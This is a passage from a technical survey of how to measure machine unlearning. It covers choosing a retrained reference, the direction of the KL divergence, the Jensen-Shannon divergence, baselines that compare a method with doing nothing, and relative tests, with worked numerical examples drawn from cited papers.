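Requiring the reference to be independent of the forget set still leaves many choices. Georgiev and colleagues call a distribution of models "safe" if none of the models has trained on the forget set. In their view, any useful distribution that does not depend on the forget set would suffice, including one from a different training algorithm or one made of ensembles, which combine several networks. The distribution must be useful because a procedure that always outputs the same constant is also independent of the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues point out that the divergence is zero if both the unlearning method and the reference output this constant.

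Using any safe distribution as the reference makes sense if the aim is to show that a model is safe. If U matches one, it reveals nothing about the forget set beyond what the retain set already reveals. But a large distance from a safe distribution is harder to interpret. Suppose the margins of retrained networks on some input follow N(m, 1), and the reference is an ensemble that averages the margins of ten such networks, which gives N(m, 1/10). Ordinary retraining would then score KL(reference‖U) = 0.70 nats, even though the forget set influenced neither distribution. Georgiev and colleagues use ordinary retraining as the reference unless they state otherwise.

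The experiments of Tang and Khanna suggest that the training algorithm can matter in practice. They compare ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small change in the worst direction. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained original networks with each algorithm and then used each for unlearning. The unlearning method raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The reference was a set of networks retrained with SGD. The scores below are averages over three forget sets, and lower is better:

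| Original trained with | Unlearned with | Forget, retain and test data | Forget data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | SGD | 0.097 | 0.093 |
| SGD | SAM | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| SAM | SGD | 0.101 | 0.110 |
| SAM | SAM | 0.089 | 0.144 |

Tang and Khanna note that a reference retrained with SGD does not favour unlearning with SAM. SAM still brought the networks closer to the reference overall, but it did worse on the forget data alone.

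The comparison between original networks is more relevant to the choice of reference. With the unlearning algorithm held fixed, originals trained with SAM scored worse than originals trained with SGD in both columns. Part of this gap may come from a mismatch with the reference, which was trained with SGD, since perfect unlearning should turn a SAM-trained network into one trained with SAM without the forget set. But data may also be harder to remove from SAM-trained networks. Scoring the same unlearned networks against references retrained with SAM and with SGD would help separate the two explanations.

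Georgiev and colleagues explain why this problem especially affects deep networks. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, and any algorithm that reaches it gives the same model. In a deep network, the loss and the data do not determine the final weights, so R also depends on the rest of the training recipe.

### Settings tuned with the forget set present

Most evaluations retrain with the original settings. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* keeps the learning rate and the number of epochs, and Tang and Khanna also use the same settings for both runs. The only deliberate difference between O and R is then the data, so the gap between them is easy to interpret. But developers usually choose those settings by comparing alternatives on data that include the forget set, so the settings may carry some of its influence.

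A prior fitted to the data makes this effect easy to calculate. In the ten-point example, replace the flat prior with N(0, s), and choose the s that makes the observed data most probable. All ten measurements average 1.0, which gives s = 0.9. The eight that remain average 0.5, which gives s = 0.125. The two deleted measurements had made large values of θ seem more plausible in advance. The original posterior is now N(0.90, 0.090), and there are two candidates for the reference:

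| Prior used for retraining | Retrained reference | KL from the original | KL from exact division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, s = 0.9 | N(0.44, 0.110) | 0.98 | 0 |
| Refitted, s = 0.125 | N(0.25, 0.063) | 3.42 | 0.38 |

"Exact division" means dividing the original posterior by the likelihood of the two deleted measurements. This removes their direct effect but keeps the prior they helped to choose, so the result matches the first reference exactly and differs from the second by 0.38 nats. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* lists fitting the prior to the data and tuning on a validation set as practices that can make unlearning harder.

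Strictly, the first reference breaks the independence rule. One way to fix this is to count tuning as part of the training algorithm, so that retraining repeats the search for settings on the retain set instead of reusing the original settings. Likewise, if the original run ended when its validation loss stopped improving, the retrained run should follow that rule rather than stop at the same epoch.

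Retraining on less data for the same number of epochs means fewer weight updates. Tang and Khanna remove 3,000 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images and train both the original and the retrained network for 200 epochs, so the retrained network receives about 6% fewer updates. Matching the number of updates instead would show it each remaining image more often. Regularisation involves a similar choice. In the Gibbs version of the ten-point example, retraining with the old factor gives exact deletion a score of 0.013 nats instead of zero.

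If the operator originally tried 20 settings, repeating the search takes about 20 times as much compute as retraining once, before any repetition over seeds. O and R can then also differ in their settings as well as their data, so a large gap no longer shows that an unlearning method handled the examples badly. Retraining with the original settings is therefore better for comparing unlearning methods, as long as every method starts from the same original model. To claim that a model behaves as if the data had never existed, the operator has to repeat the search without the data.

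*Position* (2026) argues that evaluators should name their reference model and say how it was produced. It recommends retraining with matched hyperparameters where possible and otherwise using the strongest reasonable proxy, which is often necessary for language models. Evaluators should also report which data the developers used to choose those hyperparameters, because the forget set can influence one reference but not another with identical settings.

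## Does it matter which way the divergence is taken?

After choosing a reference, an evaluator must also choose between KL(U‖R) and KL(R‖U). When U and R don't match exactly, the two divergences can differ several-fold and can rank a pair of unlearned models in opposite orders.

### What each direction punishes

KL(U‖R) penalizes the unlearned model U for assigning high probability to outcomes that the retrained model R makes unlikely, while KL(R‖U) penalizes U for nearly ruling out outcomes that R allows.

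Suppose the retrained classifier gives two classes the probabilities R = (0.9, 0.1), and the unlearned one gives U = (0.999, 0.001). Then

KL(R‖U) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.001) = −0.094 + 0.461 = 0.37 nats

KL(U‖R) = 0.999 ln(0.999/0.9) + 0.001 ln(0.001/0.1) = 0.104 − 0.005 = 0.10 nats.

The unlearned model assigns the second class a probability of 0.001, while the retrained model assigns it 0.1. These probabilities are the weights the class receives in the two divergences, so it dominates KL(R‖U) but hardly affects KL(U‖R). If the unlearned model's confidence in the first class rises to 0.999999, KL(R‖U) rises to 1.06 nats, and it grows without limit as that confidence approaches 1. KL(U‖R) stays below ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, however confident the model becomes.

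A second unlearned model might err the other way and be too cautious:

| Unlearned prediction | KL(U‖R) | KL(R‖U) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.999, 0.001) | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The overconfident model is better by the first score and worse by the second. This matters for unlearning because networks tend to make very confident predictions on their training examples, so a method that has removed little will often leave predictions like those in the first row. If the retrained model favours the same class with somewhat less confidence, KL(U‖R) gives only a small penalty for this leftover memorisation.

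For distributions over parameters, the two directions favour different widths. In the earlier example of two correlated parameters, the independent Gaussians that minimise KL(U‖R) have variances of 0.19, although the true variances are 1. Minimising KL(R‖U) instead gives each parameter a variance of 1. The narrow distribution scores 0.83 nats on KL(U‖R) and 3.43 on KL(R‖U), and the wide one has the same scores reversed. The narrow distribution leaves out much of what is plausible under R, while the wide one covers all of R but also includes combinations that are very unlikely under R, such as a high value of one parameter with a low value of the other.

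The direction matters less as the models get closer. For U = (0.89, 0.11), both divergences from the retrained prediction are about 0.0005 nats.

### "Forward" and "reverse"

Nguyen and colleagues call KL(R‖U) the "reverse" KL, and Montcho and colleagues describe minimising KL(U‖R) as a "forward-KL projection". In both papers, the forward direction puts the candidate first and the target second.

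Many other writers on machine learning use the opposite convention, calling the divergence forward when the target comes first, as in maximum-likelihood training, where the average is taken over real data. By that convention, the usual objective of variational inference and the EUBO are both reverse KL. Saying that a method "uses reverse KL" is therefore ambiguous without the formula.

### Which direction published scores use

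In *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) test a method that needs no access to the retain set. They average KL(R‖U) over the whole dataset, including training and validation images, and for one task they also report a divergence on the forget set alone. The table lists their main score beside those discussed so far.

| Paper | What it compares | Direction | Inputs |
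|---|---|---|---|
| Golatkar and colleagues | Weights over random seeds | KL(U‖R) | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Posteriors over parameters | KL(U‖R) | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Predictions averaged over a posterior | KL(U‖R) | Forget and retain sets, separately |
| Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues | Class probabilities of two networks | KL(U‖R) | Forget set |
| Cheng and colleagues | Class probabilities of two networks | KL(R‖U) | Training and validation data together |
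| Georgiev and colleagues | Margins over many networks | KL(R‖U) | Each input separately |

The choice of inputs can change a score as much as the direction does. Suppose the forget set is 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images, and the unlearned model matches the retrained one exactly on all the others. A divergence that averages 0.38 nats over the forget set then averages 0.03 nats over the whole dataset. A reader who saw only these two numbers might think they came from two different methods, one mediocre and one very good.

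No formula converts one direction into the other, and a small value in one does not guarantee a small value in the other. In the two-class example, KL(R‖U) can grow without limit while KL(U‖R) stays near 0.1. Numbers from two papers are comparable only if the papers share the dataset, the forget set, the kind of reference, the object compared, the direction, the inputs and the base of the logarithm. If any of these differ, even the ranking of methods may change. A score of exactly zero shows a perfect match only on the inputs and the object that the evaluator examined.

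For class probabilities, computing both directions takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator already has every number the two formulas need. Publishing both would let readers see whether a method's errors are mostly overconfidence or mostly misplaced probability. Computing both is harder for posteriors over parameters, because KL(R‖U) requires an average over R, which may have no convenient form.

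### Training in one direction and scoring in the other

A method can also minimise a divergence during unlearning, and the direction need not match the one used for scoring. Nguyen and colleagues trained models in both directions and scored all of them with KL(U‖R). The models trained on KL(U‖R) often scored worse than those trained on KL(R‖U), even though their training and scoring directions matched. This happened because training used the surrogate reference, which can be badly wrong, while scoring used a retrained model.

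The surrogate depends on q, the approximate posterior given all the data. Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons why q is least reliable where its density is small. Variational inference often makes q too narrow, so q can be close to zero where O is not. The optimiser also estimates its objective from samples of θ drawn from q, which rarely include values where q is small, so errors there are rarely corrected.

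The EUBO averages over draws from U, and U can move into the tails of q, where the penalty for leaving q is unreliable. If the forget set's likelihood falls faster than q does, the objective keeps improving as U moves away from the data.

The earlier failure from *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* shows how far this can go. There q is N(0, 1), and the deleted observation has log likelihood −(θ − 1)². For a candidate N(m, 1), the EUBO works out at

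−0.5m² + 2m − 2.

The objective is −2 at m = 0, where the method starts, and −72 at m = −10. It has no minimum, so an optimiser that runs for long enough ends up arbitrarily far from the correct peak near −0.9.

### The adjusted likelihood

Nguyen and colleagues limit the damage with the threshold λ mentioned earlier, which changes the likelihood of the forget set where q is small:

p_adj(forget|θ; λ) = p(forget|θ) if q(θ) > λ max q, and 1 otherwise.

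Dividing by 1 leaves q unchanged. At λ = 0, the method uses the real likelihood everywhere. For a Gaussian q with one parameter, it uses the real likelihood within 3.7 standard deviations of the mean at λ = 0.001, and within 9.6 at λ = 10⁻²⁰.

A positive threshold makes the target a proper distribution again, but not necessarily the right one. In the N(0, 1) example, the adjusted surrogate always peaks at the edge of the permitted region, which is at −1.2 for λ = 0.5, −3.7 for λ = 0.001 and −9.6 for λ = 10⁻²⁰. When the division fails this badly, the user's choice of λ largely determines the answer.

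The effect of λ also depends on the number of parameters, so a value that works for one model may prevent nearly all unlearning in another. In a Gaussian with 20 parameters, most of the probability lies far from the peak, where the density is much lower. Only about 16% of draws have a density above the threshold at λ = 0.001, compared with more than 99% at λ = 10⁻⁹.

### Why the opposite direction is more protected

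The alternative is to minimise KL(surrogate‖U). Nguyen and colleagues rewrite it as

KL(surrogate‖U) = C₀ − C₁ E_q[ log U(θ) / p(forget|θ) ],

where C₀ and C₁ do not depend on U, and C₁ is positive. The average now runs over draws from q, which stays fixed throughout. Each draw gets a weight of 1/p(forget|θ), so the values of θ that explain the deleted data worst count the most, and the method fits U to the weighted draws. If U is a Gaussian, the best fit has the weighted mean of the draws as its mean. It cannot lie outside the range of values that q actually produced, however absurd the surrogate is further out.

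This protection comes more from the sampling than from the divergence. In the N(0, 1) example, the surrogate has infinite total probability, so KL(surrogate‖U) does not exist. A finite set of draws still gives a finite result because no draw lands far into the tails. With many more draws, the extreme ones would carry enormous weights and pull U outwards.

This direction is less accurate when the correct answer lies some way from q. In the ten-point example, half of R lies below 0.5, but only about 6% of draws from O do, so those few draws have to represent half of the target. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 100 weighted draws from O give only as much information as three or four draws from R. The estimate is therefore noisy and tends to stop short of R, so this direction is more likely to remove too little than to wreck the model.

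Minimising KL(surrogate‖U) also tends to make U too wide, as in the two-parameter example. Nguyen and colleagues scored the results with KL(U‖R), which penalises excess width, so their test does not favour training with KL(surrogate‖U).

### What happened at λ = 0

Nguyen and colleagues first illustrated the difference with a single parameter. They drew 20 samples from a Gamma distribution, a distribution over positive numbers, and treated its rate as known and its shape α as unknown. They deleted the five smallest samples, which should raise the estimate of α. The prior and all the approximate posteriors were Gaussian.

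With λ = 0.001, minimising the EUBO gave a distribution close to the one from retraining. With λ = 10⁻²⁰, the distribution was further away and much too narrow. With λ = 0, it had moved in the right direction but far past the target, with a huge share of the probability at values of α beyond the edge of the plot. Minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction gave a result reasonably close to the retrained one even at λ = 0.

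In the second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on "two moons", a standard synthetic dataset whose points form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The classifier is a sparse Gaussian process, which represents an unknown function by its values at a few chosen inputs, here 20. They then deleted points, mostly from the yellow class. Retraining without them made the blue class somewhat more probable where the deleted points had been.

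At λ = 10⁻⁹, the EUBO method's predictions were closer to the retrained model's than the original model's were. At λ = 0, they were much further away than the original model's on both the forget set and the retain set. The model now predicted blue with high probability in the region that had contained the deleted yellow points. It had been trained to contradict the deleted data, which retraining would not do. Using the opposite direction of the KL divergence at λ = 0 gave a divergence far below the original model's on both sets.

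They report these two experiments as plots. For a third, they deleted a cluster of points from the four-coefficient regression mentioned earlier, which fits a cubic curve, and they give the parameter gap itself. All the scores are KL(U‖R) in nats, and the original model scores 0.1170:

| λ | Trained with the EUBO | Trained in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1143 | 0.1012 |
| 0.1 | 0.0899 | 0.0600 |
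| 0 | 266.68 | 0.0158 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 helped both methods because it allowed more of the deletion to take place. Removing the threshold helped only the second method, whose remaining gap to the reference is about 14% of the original model's. Without the threshold, the EUBO method ended more than two thousand times further from the reference than the original model was.

The EUBO can work at λ = 0. Nguyen and colleagues also used no threshold in the earlier example where deletion removes one of two Gaussians, and both directions worked well. The forget set's likelihood in that example is 1 + exp(2θ − 2), which never falls below 1. Dividing by it can't inflate the tails of q, so the surrogate has no distant region to attract U. The risk of failure depends on how the likelihood of the deleted data behaves where q is small, which an operator can examine before choosing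 an objective.

### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

An evaluator who does not want to choose a direction can compare both distributions with their average, M = ½(U + R):

JS(U, R) = ½ KL(U‖M) + ½ KL(R‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the KL divergences from U and R to their average, M. Swapping U and R leaves it unchanged. It is never infinite, because M is at least half of U and at least half of R everywhere, so neither U/M nor R/M can exceed 2. Its maximum is ln 2, which is 0.693 nats or 1 bit. Andreou and colleagues include it in their evaluation framework with a range of 0 to 1, which implies base-2 logarithms, and compute it on the whole test set and on its forget and retain parts.

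Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw an outcome from U or from R, and shows you only the outcome. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information that the outcome gives you about the flip. It can't exceed one bit, because a fair coin flip contains only one bit of information, and it reaches one bit when you can always tell which model produced the outcome.

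For the same reason, the score cannot show how badly an unlearning method has failed. In the ten-point example, where R is N(0.5, 1/8), the candidates N(−5, 1/8) and N(−50, 1/8) both score almost exactly 0.693 nats, although their KL divergences from R are 121 and 10,201 nats. Two single networks with different weights, treated as points, also score 0.693 however similar they are, which is no more informative than the infinite KL divergence between them.

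The score is also lenient towards overconfidence, even though it is symmetric. Against the retrained prediction (0.9, 0.1), the overconfident prediction (0.999, 0.001) scores 0.033 nats and the cautious prediction (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.063, which is the same ranking as KL(U‖R) gives. Raising the confidence to 0.999999 increases the first score only to 0.036, but it nearly triples KL(R‖U).

When two distributions are close, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of their KL divergence in either direction, if both are in nats. A lower number in a paper that uses Jensen-Shannon divergence may therefore reflect the formula rather than better unlearning.

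Switching to the Jensen-Shannon divergence also loses results that depend on KL. The EUBO works because R drops out of the objective except for a constant, which doesn't happen when R is inside the average M. The bound on how much information about the forget set remains in the weights needs KL(U‖R) too.

When a model gives the target word a low probability, the Jensen-Shannon divergence has a much smaller gradient than KL(target‖model), a property that may be more useful in a training loss than in a score. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to train language models to answer questions about the forget set with a fixed refusal, while keeping their outputs on other questions close to the original model's. If the model currently gives the next word of the refusal probability s, the total size of the gradient with respect to the model's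 raw output scores is 2(1 − s) for KL(target‖model) and s(1 − s) ln((1 + s)/s) for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. At s = 0.001, these are 2.0 and 0.007.

At the start of unlearning, the refusal has a low probability, so the KL loss has its largest gradient when the loss that protects the other answers has a gradient of zero. Singh and colleagues found that this caused an early, lasting drop in the quality of the model's answers. With the Jensen-Shannon loss, the two gradients stayed balanced and the quality held up. This loss responds only weakly to a target that the model gives almost no probability, which helps in training because it keeps the first steps small. In an evaluation, the same weak response can hide that an unlearned model gives almost no probability to answers the retrained model could plausibly give.

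## How does a score compare with doing nothing?

A divergence of 0.05 nats could come from excellent unlearning, or from a forget set that hardly affected the model in the first place. To tell these apart, an evaluator can score the original model against the same retrained reference. The result, KL(O‖R), is the no-unlearning baseline, which is the score a method earns by returning the model unchanged. Dividing by it gives the share of the gap that remains:

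ratio = KL(U‖R) / KL(O‖R).

A ratio of 0 means that U matches R. A ratio of 1 means that U is no closer to R than O was, and a higher ratio means that it is further away. Both divergences must use the same reference, inputs and direction. If the score is KL(R‖U), the baseline is KL(R‖O), which in the ten-point example is 1.26 nats instead of 1.01.

### The ratio in the ten-point example

In that example O is N(1.0, 1/10) and R is N(0.5, 1/8). Suppose an unlearning method moves the mean to m but leaves the variance at 1/10. The formula for two Gaussians then gives

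KL(U‖R) = 0.01 + 4(m − 0.5)².

| Mean after unlearning | KL(U‖R) in nats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no change) | 1.01 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.26 | 26% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0 | 1.01 | 100% |
| −0.1 | 1.45 | 143% |

The divergence grows with the square of the distance, so moving the mean halfway to the target leaves about a quarter of the divergence. A ratio of 26% therefore doesn't mean that the method removed 74% of the forget set's influence.

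The score also doesn't show which side of the target a model is on. At m = 0 the method has overshot, yet its score equals the baseline. At m = −0.1 it scores worse than doing nothing. Also measuring the divergence from the original model would reveal the overshoot, since KL(U‖O) is zero for an unchanged model and 5.0 nats at m = 0.

Unlearning in a neural network can go too far on some examples while not going far enough on others. Georgiev and colleagues followed individual CIFAR-10 images during SCRUB, a method that raises the loss on the forget set while trying to preserve performance on other data. For each image, they fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of retrained networks and tracked how probable the unlearned networks' average output was under it. The unlearned outputs reached the retrained ones at different times for different images, and many then moved past them, so no single stopping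 point suited every image. One average score would combine both kinds of error.

### When there is little to remove

Nguyen and colleagues trained a five-parameter logistic regression to recognise forged banknotes, then deleted 412 of the 1,372 banknotes at random. Although this removed 30% of the data, the baseline was only about 0.001 nats per prediction. A method that unlearned nothing could therefore get a score that looks excellent.

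With Gaussian posteriors, training on KL(surrogate‖U) ended close to the baseline, and the EUBO gave a useless model when the threshold λ on the adjusted likelihood was small. Both methods worked well with normalising flows, which are neural networks that reshape a simple distribution into a more flexible one.

A rough calculation shows why random deletion has so little effect. Suppose a model with d parameters fits its data well, and someone deletes a random fraction f of the examples. O and R still share most of their data, so each parameter's mean typically shifts by about √f posterior standard deviations. Each parameter contributes half the square of its shift, which gives

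KL(O‖R) ≈ d f / 2.

For the banknotes, the rule gives 5 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.75 nats between the posteriors. That gap is roughly the sum of the predictive gaps over the 960 remaining banknotes, so each prediction differs by about 0.0008 nats on average, close to the reported baseline. For two of ten measurements, the rule gives 0.1 nats, but deleting the two in the ten-point example changes the posterior by ten times as much because both were unusually high.

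Nguyen and colleagues studied the same effect on the two-moons data. They measured how informative a forget set is by how much adding it to the retain set reduces the entropy of the parameters. Twenty random points reduced the entropy by 0.27. Thirty points from one end of the yellow class reduced it by 1.59, forty by 2.06, and all fifty yellow points by 3.86. A random point usually has neighbours that provide much the same information, but a cluster can be the only evidence for part of the boundary between the classes. For the random points, the baseline was about 0.002 nats on the retain set and 0.004 on the forget set, and it generally rose as the forget set became more informative.

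Entropy is an imperfect guide to the baseline because it measures how spread out the model's distribution is, not where it is centered. In the ten-point example, deleting any two measurements changes the entropy by 0.11 nats. But the baseline is 1.01 nats if both measurements equal 3, and only 0.01 nats if both equal the average of 1.0.

The two-moons results also show why a ratio should be reported with the raw scores. With random deletions and no threshold, the EUBO method scored worse than doing nothing, but both scores were tiny, so its predictions were still almost the same as the retrained model's. With the whole yellow class deleted, every method except the EUBO without a threshold scored better than doing nothing, but Nguyen and colleagues judged from plots of the predictions that none of them had done very well.

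In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the deleted images were also a random sample, and the baseline was about 0.1 nats. With λ at 10⁻⁹ or more, neither method noticeably improved on this baseline. Without a threshold, training on KL(surrogate‖U) brought the score below the baseline, but the EUBO method got worse.

On 10,000 test images, the model trained on KL(surrogate‖U) predicted the same class as the retrained model 99.34% of the time and the same class as the original 99.22% of the time. Whenever it agreed with the original, it also agreed with the retrained model. So unlearning changed the original's prediction to the retrained model's on 12 images, and to a class that matched neither on 66. The three models agree so often that predicted classes are almost no help in judging the unlearning.

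The baseline also depends on how the evaluator represents the posterior. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced independent Gaussians with Gaussians that allow correlations, the Fashion-MNIST baseline fell, even though the forget set was the same. Part of the gap between O and R can therefore come from the fitting method.

### A large baseline

The largest experiment of Nguyen and colleagues used a dataset of about 2 million flights, of which they deleted 100,000. The model was a sparse Gaussian process with 50 chosen inputs, and they scored the posterior over the function's values at those inputs. The baseline was 4,344.09 nats. The scores are again KL(U‖R):

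| λ | Trained with the EUBO | Ratio | Trained in the opposite direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹¹ | 2,194.49 | 50.5% | 418.42 | 9.6% |
| 10⁻¹³ | 1,943.00 | 44.7% | 367.12 | 8.5% |
| 0 | 2,629.71 | 60.5% | 455.11 | 10.5% |

Every version beat doing nothing, and training in the opposite direction removed about 90% of the divergence, but the remaining 367 nats is still large. If it came entirely from errors in the means, spread evenly over 50 independent values, each value would be off by 3.8 standard deviations. Millions of flights make the posterior very narrow, so a parameter shift that hardly affects predictions can still produce a large divergence.

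The baseline is surprisingly large. The deleted flights are 5% of the data, and for a random 5% the rule above gives 50 × 0.05 / 2, or about 1.3 nats. The reported figure is over three thousand times larger. Either these flights were very unlike the rest, or much of the gap comes from something else, such as the optimiser stopping in different places on the two runs. Retraining a second time on the same retain set would help show which.

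### The retrain-to-retrain distance

The retrain-to-retrain distance is the distance between two independent sets of retrained models. None of these models was trained on the forget set, so this is the lowest score to expect from an unlearning method in practice. It is usually above zero, even when both sets come from the same training procedure.

One reason is that evaluators estimate distributions from limited samples. Suppose two people each flip the same fair coin 100 times and estimate its probability of heads. The KL divergence between their estimates averages about 0.01 nats, even though the true divergence is zero. With 20 flips each, it averages about 0.05 nats.

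*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) uses KLoM, which compares the margins of many unlearned and many retrained networks on each image. With 20 or 50 networks per set, the original and retrained networks seemed far apart even on retained and validation images, where they should be close. The distributions of margins became stable only after about 80 networks, and the researchers used 100.

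With both ends of the scale, one can estimate how much of the removable gap is left:

(score − retrain-to-retrain distance) / (baseline − retrain-to-retrain distance).

Suppose the baseline is 0.30, the retrain-to-retrain distance is 0.20 and a method scores 0.22. The removable gap is 0.10, and only 20% of it remains. The simple ratio of score to baseline is 73%, which makes the method look poor. If the baseline were 0.21 instead, the removable gap would be only 0.01, and small random errors could decide which method came first. The evaluator should compute all three numbers with the same number of models and the same estimator.

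Some popular datasets may be close to this second case. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues measured KLoM between original and retrained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after removing 10% of the training images. The 95th percentile, the score that only the worst 5% of images exceed, was 1.79 on the forget set, 1.65 on the retain set and 1.71 on validation images that neither network had trained on. The score is only slightly higher for the deleted images, which the researchers attribute to near-duplicates in the data. They warn that any method may appear to succeed on MNIST by doing very little, and recommend checking whether the baseline is clearly higher on the forget set than on the other sets.

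### Does gradient ascent beat the starting model?

Training uses gradient descent to lower the loss. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set, and descent-ascent also runs ordinary descent on the retain set to limit the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested whether either method brings a network closer to the retrained model than it was before unlearning.

They trained ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 and used nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images. Three sets were random, and the other six contained images that lie far along the main patterns in how training examples influence predictions. They tried 35 combinations of settings for ascent and 48 for descent-ascent, with 100 networks for each, and plotted every combination instead of only the best.

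Most runs either stayed close to the original or broke the model, with high divergences on validation images too. The result depended on the forget set:

- With 10 random images, some ascent runs came close to retraining without breaking the model.
- With images chosen along the strongest pattern of influence, no run showed any sign of unlearning.
- With images chosen along the second strongest, some descent-ascent runs improved the forget set's score without breaking the model. They took about a quarter of the compute of retraining, to remove 0.2% of the data.

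The successes are less useful than they look. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that trying enough settings on a small enough forget set is likely to produce a run that scores well, and that choosing that run after seeing the scores gives a false impression of success. An operator who wanted to choose a run by KLoM would also need the retrained networks that unlearning is meant to make unnecessary.

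The researchers also prove that in a simple logistic regression, descent-ascent can move away from the retrained model from the first step. Here is an example built from their formulas. There are 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples, and one feature, which always supports the correct label, appears in half of the retained examples and a quarter of the forgotten ones. The loss is exponential, with a penalty of 0.05w² on the feature's weight w. Setting the derivative of each objective to zero gives:

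| Objective | Equation for w | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | w = 4.75 e^(−w) | 1.30 |
| Retraining | w = 5 e^(−w) | 1.33 |
| Descent-ascent | w = 2.5 e^(−w) | 0.96 |

The feature is more common among the retained examples than in the full data, so retraining raises its weight slightly, from 1.30 to 1.33. Descent-ascent lowers the weight towards 0.96, because the feature also helps with the examples whose loss the method is meant to raise. Every step down moves the weight further from the retrained value, so stopping early limits the harm but can never improve on doing nothing.

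If the feature were more common in the forget set than in the retain set, retraining would lower its weight, and descent-ascent would start by lowering it too. But descent-ascent would then push the weight toward a negative value, or its objective would have no minimum. The proof covers a simplified model in which most features don't interact. The researchers acknowledge that more complex models or methods might avoid the problem.

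Georgiev and colleagues likewise found that earlier methods often did worse overall than returning the original model unchanged. They also compared unlearning methods with partially retraining from scratch using the same compute. A method that does better than the original model but worse than partial retraining has little practical use.

### A relative test

The retraining recipe can matter more than the forget set, as it did in an experiment in *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests*. The researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and chose ten random images to forget. For each unlearning method, they produced 5,000 models and split them into ten groups of 500 to repeat each test ten times. They also retrained from scratch, once with half the epochs and once with double the batch size.

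Their first test asks whether a model's distribution is identical to that of ordinary retraining. A looser version allows the probability of any outcome to differ by a factor of up to e^0.1, or about 10%. The relative test asks instead whether the model is closer to the original than to the retrained one. The table gives the share of repetitions in which each test reported a failure:

| Model | Identical to R? | Within about 10%? | Relative test |
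|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained, half the epochs | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained, double the batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

Even the two retrained models failed the first test, though they had never seen the ten images. In the looser version, pruning did better than either. A likely explanation is that ten images hardly change a network, so the original is already close to R, and a lightly modified original is close too. Halving the epochs changes a network more than those ten images did.

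Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, calls such results false positives and proposes the relative test as the remedy. The researchers would ideally check whether a model matches any distribution that some retraining recipe could produce, but they know of no practical way to do this.

The relative test measures distance by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between two distributions in the average value of any function from a chosen family of smooth functions. It assumes that MMD(U, R) is no greater than MMD(U, O), and reports a failure only if the samples give strong evidence against this. The researchers used MMD because statisticians know how the errors in its two estimated distances vary together, which nobody has yet worked out for their KL estimates. In the first test, a version based on a regularised KL divergence also missed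 most of the differences. It detected the halved epochs in half of the repetitions, fine-tuning in a fifth and the other four models in none, so a low KL estimate can reflect a weak estimator.

Random labelling was the only approximate method that passed the relative test. It trains the network on the forget set with random labels and then fine-tunes it on the retain set. Ribero cautions that the team used simplified versions of all the methods, so the results are not a ranking.

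A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure. With too few models, the test will rarely produce strong evidence against any method, so most will pass. The test doesn't limit how far U may be from R. Under the same comparison, with KL in place of MMD, the model in the ten-point example with its mean at 0.75 passes, although 26% of the baseline remains. So does a model with its mean at −10, which is 441 nats from R but 605 from O. Because a ruined model can pass if it is even further from the original, the relative test should be reported with the size of KL(U‖R).

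## Can the gap be measured in the weights of a neural network?

The Bayesian models in the earlier examples have known densities, so a formula gives their parameter gap. A deep network has no such density, since one training run gives only a single list of weights, often millions of them.

For a large network, no practical number of runs is enough to estimate how the weights vary over random seeds. A hundred runs can describe the joint distribution of two weights fairly well, but in a space of a million dimensions, a hundred points lie in a flat slice of at most 99 dimensions. A Gaussian fitted to them gives zero probability to everything outside that slice, and a second hundred runs would almost certainly fall outside it. The estimated divergence between the two sets of retrained networks would then be infinite, even though both came from the same procedure.

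Comparing just two networks doesn't help, since the divergence between single points is infinite too. Adding random noise to the weights solves this by replacing each point with a distribution of known density. Golatkar and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind for deep networks in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*.

### What an attacker can learn from the weights

Golatkar and colleagues call their unlearning step a scrubbing function, S. It takes the original weights w and returns altered ones, usually with some noise added. They assume an attacker who uses a "readout function" to compute something from the altered weights, such as the network's confidence on a photograph or the time it takes to relearn the forget set. Scrubbing succeeds for a given readout function if the function's result has the same distribution for the scrubbed network as for a retrained network that has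 undergone a further processing step, S₀.

U is the distribution of the scrubbed weights, and R is that of the retrained weights after S₀ is applied. KL(U‖R) is useful because its average over possible forget sets limits how much any readout can reveal about the forgotten data.

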